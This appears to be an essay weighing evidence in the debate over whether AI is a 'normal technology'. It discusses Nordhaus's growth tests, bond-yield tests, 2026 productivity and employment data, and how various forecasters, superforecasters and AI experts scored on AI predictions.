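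None of this directly refutes slow diffusion. Kapoor and Narayanan had said in advance that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect gradual effects even if capabilities advance quickly. But they had partly based that expectation on limits to what AI could learn. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* singles out their argument that progress cannot outpace deployment, because developers of systems such as driverless cars need data from the field to train the next version. Mathematics lacks that constraint because a computer can check a proof in the laboratory. It is more like the game-playing program AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and which Kapoor and Narayanan had already treated as an exception. The results of 2026 therefore weaken the argument where answers are easy to check, but they are much poorer evidence about hospitals.

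### What Kapoor and Narayanan have revised and defended

Kapoor and Narayanan have defended their account of adoption most firmly. When people argue that AI is spreading unusually fast, they often cite ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that these were curious early users, that the next 100 million took about a year, and that having access to a tool is not the same as using it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

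Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their minds about why AI adoption feels so fast. They used to attribute the feeling to a bias that makes any current change seem bigger than past ones, but they now think it has a real cause. People bought computers and internet connections over years, but new AI abilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them.

They have also narrowed the thesis. In May 2026 they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their argument about jobs but thought AI posed dangers that justified extraordinary government action. They pointed out that a criminal doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganise before misusing AI. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, not on how slowly firms adopt AI.

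In July, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. The guide had already acknowledged that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if such improvement happens. But nobody has said how much self-improvement would trigger the exception. If progress doubled again next year, a defender could either call it normal or say that a discontinuity had occurred and the framework no longer applied.

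According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, Narayanan once made a more specific commitment, saying he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. This has a date, and it would be a good test if he also said which tasks the assistant must complete and how often.

### Nordhaus's tests

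The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a growth explosion years before this debate. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked whether cheap computing could make growth speed up without limit, as in Roodman's model of world output. His answer depends on how easily people can replace other things with computation.

Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper. If firms respond by using only five times as much, they spend half as much on it as before. Computing then becomes a smaller part of the economy, and growth depends on whatever is slow to improve, such as nursing or construction. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If firms use twenty times as much, their spending doubles. Computing, the fastest-improving part of the economy, then becomes a larger share of it, and growth speeds up.

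Nordhaus turned this into seven tests. An economy approaching an explosion should show, among other things, accelerating productivity, faster wage growth, a rising share of income going to the owners of capital, and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock. Only two of the seven tests came out positive, those for capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital. Even those two trends, projected forward, put the explosion many decades away.

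The tests are useful because they measure changes that should appear before growth explodes, so economists can repeat them every year. The 2026 figures would probably not change the overall verdict. Thompson's review, which Kapoor and Narayanan cite with approval, found that GDP growth was average and American unemployment was below 5%, so there is no sign yet of a broad acceleration. The data centre boom should have made the result for information technology's share more positive, but that alone is weak evidence of an explosion. Investors can overbuild, and heavy spending on machines raises the share whether or not the machines make anyone more productive.

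Nordhaus's tests could also miss a fast takeoff, because he looked for a gradual shift towards computing across the economy. If AI first transforms research inside a few companies, most of his indicators would move only after the takeoff they are supposed to warn of.

### The interest-rate test

Bond prices offer a way to test what investors expect before growth itself changes. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders must offer them a higher return. People who expect to be dead have even less reason. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish built a test on this in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. The standard formula behind it is

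r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, after inflation, ρ measures impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3% with growth of 2%, and 31% with growth of 30%.

When the three economists first published the argument in January 2023, long-term real yields in the United States were below 2%. They concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether beneficial or catastrophic, within 30 years. They pointed out that anyone who disagreed could make money by betting on higher rates.

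The test is much better at ruling out that investors assign a high probability to explosive growth than that they assign a low one. The table applies the formula to a 30-year bond. It assumes growth of 2% a year for ten years and then, with the probability shown, 30% a year for the next twenty.

| Chance of explosive growth after ten years | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
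| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A 10% chance of an explosion barely moves the yield because the bond still pays off normally in the other 90% of cases. A 10% chance of extinction within the 30 years would also add about 0.35 percentage points. Movements of that size are common in bond markets, so a low yield is strong evidence that investors don't think an explosion is certain, but weak evidence that they give it no chance.

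*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, studies changes in bond yields, which avoids having to explain their level. Around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024, yields on long-term US bonds typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds did the same, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. In the paper's model, the fall means that investors lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or came to think extreme outcomes, either catastrophe or great abundance, were less likely.

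The fall in bond yields is the opposite of what we would expect if investors saw each release as a step towards explosive growth. But a release moves prices only to the extent that it surprises traders. If they expected a dramatic new model and got a merely good one, yields should fall even if explosive growth is coming. There were also few releases, and central banks and government borrowing affect bond prices in the same weeks.

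A rise in yields would also be ambiguous. Governments might be borrowing more, or companies might be competing for loans to build data centres, as they would in a normal investment boom. And the people most convinced that AI will transform the world may not have enough money to move the price of government debt. Bond traders are another group of forecasters, with the advantage that they lose money when they are wrong.

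### Output, jobs and software in 2026

AI has spread fastest in the software industry, so its effects should appear there first. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

Both numbers can be true. Suppose AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast, and everything else needed for a release, such as deciding what to build and testing it, takes as long as before. Releases then rise by 30% if coding was originally about 36% of the work. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this pattern, with the human parts of the job holding back the rest. Their opponents can accept the same figures and reply that the limit disappears once AI does the other 64%.

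The evidence on jobs is mixed, and most of it concerns young people. *No Widespread Displacement…* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests that at least part of the fall elsewhere could have other causes, such as employers' reluctance to hire beginners when the economy weakens.

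None of these studies shows a collapse in employment, which is evidence against predictions of one by 2026. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a November 2026 talk published by How to Think About Technology (2026), goes further and describes people's adoption of generative AI as boringly normal.

Both a slow theory and many fast theories predict the lack of a visible effect on total GDP. The table starts from a 0.5% gain in output in 2024, the midpoint of the early estimate based on working hours, and shows that gain doubling either every four years or every year.

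| Year | Total gain, doubling every four years | Added to that year's growth | Total gain, doubling every year | Added to that year's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.6% | 0.1 points | 1% | 0.5 points |
| 2026 | 0.7% | 0.1 points | 2% | 1.0 points |
| 2027 | 0.8% | 0.1 points | 4% | 2.0 points |
| 2028 | 1.0% | 0.2 points | 8% | 3.8 points |

Up to 2026 the two paths differ by less than a point of growth a year, which a change in government spending or consumer confidence can easily hide. By 2028 they differ by nearly four points. Average growth in 2028 would rule out the faster path in the table, but not a theory in which AI has little effect until it passes some threshold and then suddenly transforms the economy. The *AI 2027* team signed a statement that AI would be normal until strong AGI, so neither they nor their opponents can count average growth today as evidence against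 the other.

### A pair of predictions with a date and a size

The two camps could settle more of their disagreement by giving probabilities for the same published number, such as output per hour in American businesses outside farming, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports every quarter. It grew by about 3% a year during the computer boom from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, so much faster growth should surprise a supporter of the normal view.

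The prediction would be about average yearly growth over 2028, 2029 and 2030, and would be graded in 2031 using the Bureau's figures. The probabilities in the table illustrate what each side might accept, but neither has agreed to them.

| Average productivity growth, 2028–2030 | Normal technology | Rapid transformation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% a year | 85% | 30% | 2.8 for normal technology |
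| 3% to 5% a year | 13% | 30% | 2.3 for rapid transformation |
| Above 5% a year | 2% | 40% | 20 for rapid transformation |

A reader who began with even odds would put 74% on the normal view if growth were below 3%, and 95% on rapid transformation if growth were above 5%. The second shift is larger because the normal view makes the more confident prediction.

Averaging over three years helps to exclude a brief jump, but a longer boom could still be temporary. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inventions like the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one, from those with longer-lasting effects on growth. If growth exceeded 5% and then fell back to 2% in the 2030s, AI's effect would look more like the light bulb's, though much larger, than like the start of explosive growth, and the forecasters would need to make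 a further prediction for the following decade.

They would also have to agree on exceptions now. One reasonable rule would cancel the bet if governments or the leading laboratories halted the training of more capable models for at least six months before the end of 2029. Ordinary regulation, electricity shortages and reluctant customers should not cancel it, because under the normal view such obstacles will slow AI down, and under the rival view AI will overcome them.

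## Eighteen months of AI forecasts, scored by forecaster

Nobody can score a forecast of productivity growth in 2030 yet, but many shorter-term forecasts about AI can already be scored. If people who hold one theory of AI had forecast much better than everyone else, that would be a reason to trust the theory about events still years away. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years on the older question of whether people with a grand theory forecast well at all.

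### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock set out to score the forecasts of political experts, although the Long Now Foundation (2007) quotes the caveat that "there are no control groups in history". He recruited 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism and asked them about events inside and outside their own fields. Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election, and that the expert divided ten points among them. The Long Now Foundation counts 28,000 forecasts, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000. The larger figure is about three times the smaller, so it probably counts the rating of each outcome rather than each question.

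In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says his major finding was that the experts were seriously overconfident. Simple algorithms outperformed them. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts still aren't useless, because other people did worse.

Tetlock called some of the experts hedgehogs, who know one thing well and fit events into a single framework, and others foxes, who are flexible and tentative. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the foxes forecast significantly better. This is a problem for structural theories, because anyone who forecasts from one of them alone is reasoning like a hedgehog.

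Tetlock later co-led a team in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. He and his collaborators called the most accurate 2% of forecasters "superforecasters". The company Good Judgment now also certifies people as superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. If AI forecasts followed the pattern of Tetlock's study, these careful generalists should have beaten the enthusiasts.

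### Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared the forecasts of several groups with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, Todd thinks a reader would have done well to expect it in six to eighteen.

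Todd also scored his own forecasts, and now thinks he underestimated the pace of AI progress. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. In August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

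| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
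| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd's forecast for 2030 was 97%, so models had nearly reached it more than three years early. He was more bullish than most of the panel, but an earlier group had been bolder. At the end of 2024, 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest, answered a survey on AI progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

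Nearly every forecast in the table was too low, but the pattern looks a little stronger than it is because Todd wrote his article in October about forecasts for December. By October, results may already have passed a forecast that was too low, but one that was too high can't fail until the deadline. Todd suspects that his own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high, but it couldn't be counted as a miss in October. The forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were already so far too low that no later result could make them right.

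The superforecasters did better at predicting AI's progress in forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that they expected AI to beat their benchmark in 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2033. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters. All three predicted dates look too late, the superforecasters' least so, although matching skilled forecasters isn't the same as beating them.

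### A date of 2054 for an event of 2026

Mathematics produced the largest miss. In December 2024, a survey of more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of the rank of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years ahead of that median. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, also count the Riemann hypothesis among the problems resolved with substantial help from AI.

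A survey median of this kind depends partly on how analysts process the answers. In earlier rounds of the same survey, respondents gave a few years, each paired with a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and combined the curves, and that both steps required judgement. Other choices would have given a somewhat different date, but they could hardly have removed most of a 28-year error.

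The panel did better in the summer of 2025, but it had an easier question. The wording in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covered any case in which AI solved or substantially assisted in solving a Millennium problem. The experts' forecast in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) was 60% by 2040. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%. Since the event has happened, a forecast of 81% has a Brier score of 0.04, one of 60% scores 0.16 and one of 30% scores 0.49.

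These scores favor the optimists but don't measure how early they expected the event. Someone who was sure that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2039 would have scored perfectly on a question with a 2040 deadline. Todd gave only a 7% chance by December 2027, which scores 0.86. The same person could have forecast 81% by 2040 and 7% by 2027, and would score very well or very badly depending on which deadline the question used.

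The conditions attached to a question matter as much as its deadline. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people gave a median of December 2035 for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). The question requires the AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish its proof, so it can stay open long after the panel's question has closed.

### The tournament of 2022

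The groups Todd ranked answered different questions at different times, so his ranking compares them only roughly. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasts Hadshar used in Cotra's model, all 169 participants had the same list of questions. They were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

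Both groups did badly on four questions about AI tests. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

Both groups overestimated progress on green technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, so their forecasts were less accurate than the experts' on AI and more accurate on green technology.

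Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median forecast of the whole crowd improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

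### Why the trend won this time

A forecaster who relies on base rates starts by asking how often similar events have happened. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium problems in the 25 years after the prize began, which gave little reason to expect another solution within months. Starting from base rates is a good habit in politics, where most of the events people fear don't happen. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a similar reason why the no-change rule did well in its tournament.

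AI's own recent record was the better guide to its progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. He often set his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the faster pace continued. He also misread the scale. If a score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated the rise from 2% to 4% more like one from 10% to 12%.

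Forecasters who extrapolated trends also made mistakes. The 421 survey respondents expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Epoch AI found that many had started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion and assumed revenue would grow two to three times a year. Even tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion, while actual revenue grew almost fivefold. The respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high.

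These scores are weak evidence against Tetlock's finding, even though the company leaders, who have staked their companies on one idea, did best and the superforecasters worst. Nobody measured the leaders' style of reasoning. They had also seen models that the public had not, and a chief executive's forecast of revenue is partly a plan. Tetlock's result also describes hedgehogs on average. Suppose twenty experts each hold a different grand theory, and each theory has a 10% chance of fitting the next 18 months. About two of the twenty will look brilliant even though the group forecasts badly, and readers will mostly remember those two.

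### How four questions can look like a landslide

The tournament's AI questions show how a few related results can exaggerate a lead. MATH consists of competition problems, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The percentages are the probabilities each group gave to what happened, and the last column divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
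|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| All four, if they are unrelated | 0.003% | 0.2% | 65 |
| All four, if they stand or fall together | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four results are not independent, because a few good years for AI would raise all the scores at once. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would give a likelihood ratio of 65, and a reader who began with even odds should then be over 98% sure that the experts had the better view of AI. But the same calculation implies that the superforecasters gave AI one chance in 32,000 of doing so well on all four, which they surely didn't believe.

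At the other extreme, suppose that if AI wins Olympiad gold, it always reaches the other three scores too. The probability of all four is then the probability of the gold medal, so the likelihood ratio is 3.7 and the reader's probability should rise only to 79%. The right ratio lies somewhere between, probably much nearer 3.7 than 65, and ten more AI benchmarks that rise together would add little to it.

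Chance alone can also produce a lead. In a Metaculus contest in summer 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93% of the time. Todd's comparison has no such test, and he judged himself on only five formal forecasts, three of which fell within his stated range.

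Forecasters who really are better at short-term questions may not be better at anything else. Among the 421 respondents, those who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk. Most forecasters, including Todd, Kapoor and Narayanan, rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. *AI 2027* made the same prediction.

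### Who writes the questions, and who grades them

Forecasters often choose their own questions and grade their own answers. Each annual *State of AI Report*, a review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades them. Its record for 2018 to 2025 is 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

That is a success rate of 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partial hits count half, and 67% if they count fully. The predictions made in 2025 scored two hits, five partials and three misses, so their rate ranges from 20% to 70% depending on how partials are counted. The compilers keep the original wording, publish a reason for every verdict and tell readers to be suspicious of the partials. They also count a prediction that comes true late as a miss. For example, in 2023 they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training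 a single model within a year, which nobody did until after the deadline.

A hit rate can't be used to judge skill without knowing how likely the predictions were. A rate of 48% is impressive if the average prediction had a 20% chance of coming true anyway, but poor if it had a 60% chance. The breakdown by topic is more useful. In an analysis of the predictions made up to 2024, which gave half credit for partly correct ones, those about industry scored 75% and those about geopolitics and investment scored 38%, though there were only four of each. Kokotajlo's record is also weak on governments.

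A forecaster who grades alone can also change what a question meant. In August 2026, five months before the deadline, a forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) marked ten predictions for the year with help from two AI models. One gave a 20% chance that AI would write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue would publish. AI systems had proved new theorems, but readers doubted that the systems could explain them well enough, and the forecaster called the prediction beaten "in spirit". Its Brier score is 0.64 if counted as true and 0.04 if counted as false. Generosity towards AI made this forecast look worse, so bias in self-grading need not come from vanity. The forecaster also admits to choosing milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI too.

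Outside graders remove the temptation for forecasters to score themselves generously, but grading still requires judgement. Nobody could score the AI Digest survey's question about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category. According to the comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute misreported a LEAP question whose answer depended on later opinion rather than facts, and corrected the error after titotal explained it.

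Outsiders can also choose questions that make forecasters look good or bad. In AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), only one of five settled predictions had come true by August. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger is a selection of the loudest claims, and it counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure. Todd allows up to 18 months and would call the same prediction a near miss, so both assessments of the executives can be right. Many of the executives' other statements are too vague to grade. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* quotes Altman saying in January 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI," a statement that gives no date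 or test.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and the experts 9%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour, and if he hasn't, about 1.09 in the superforecasters' favour. Neither group can grade itself on this question, but the answer will depend on one philosopher's opinion of what counts as AGI.
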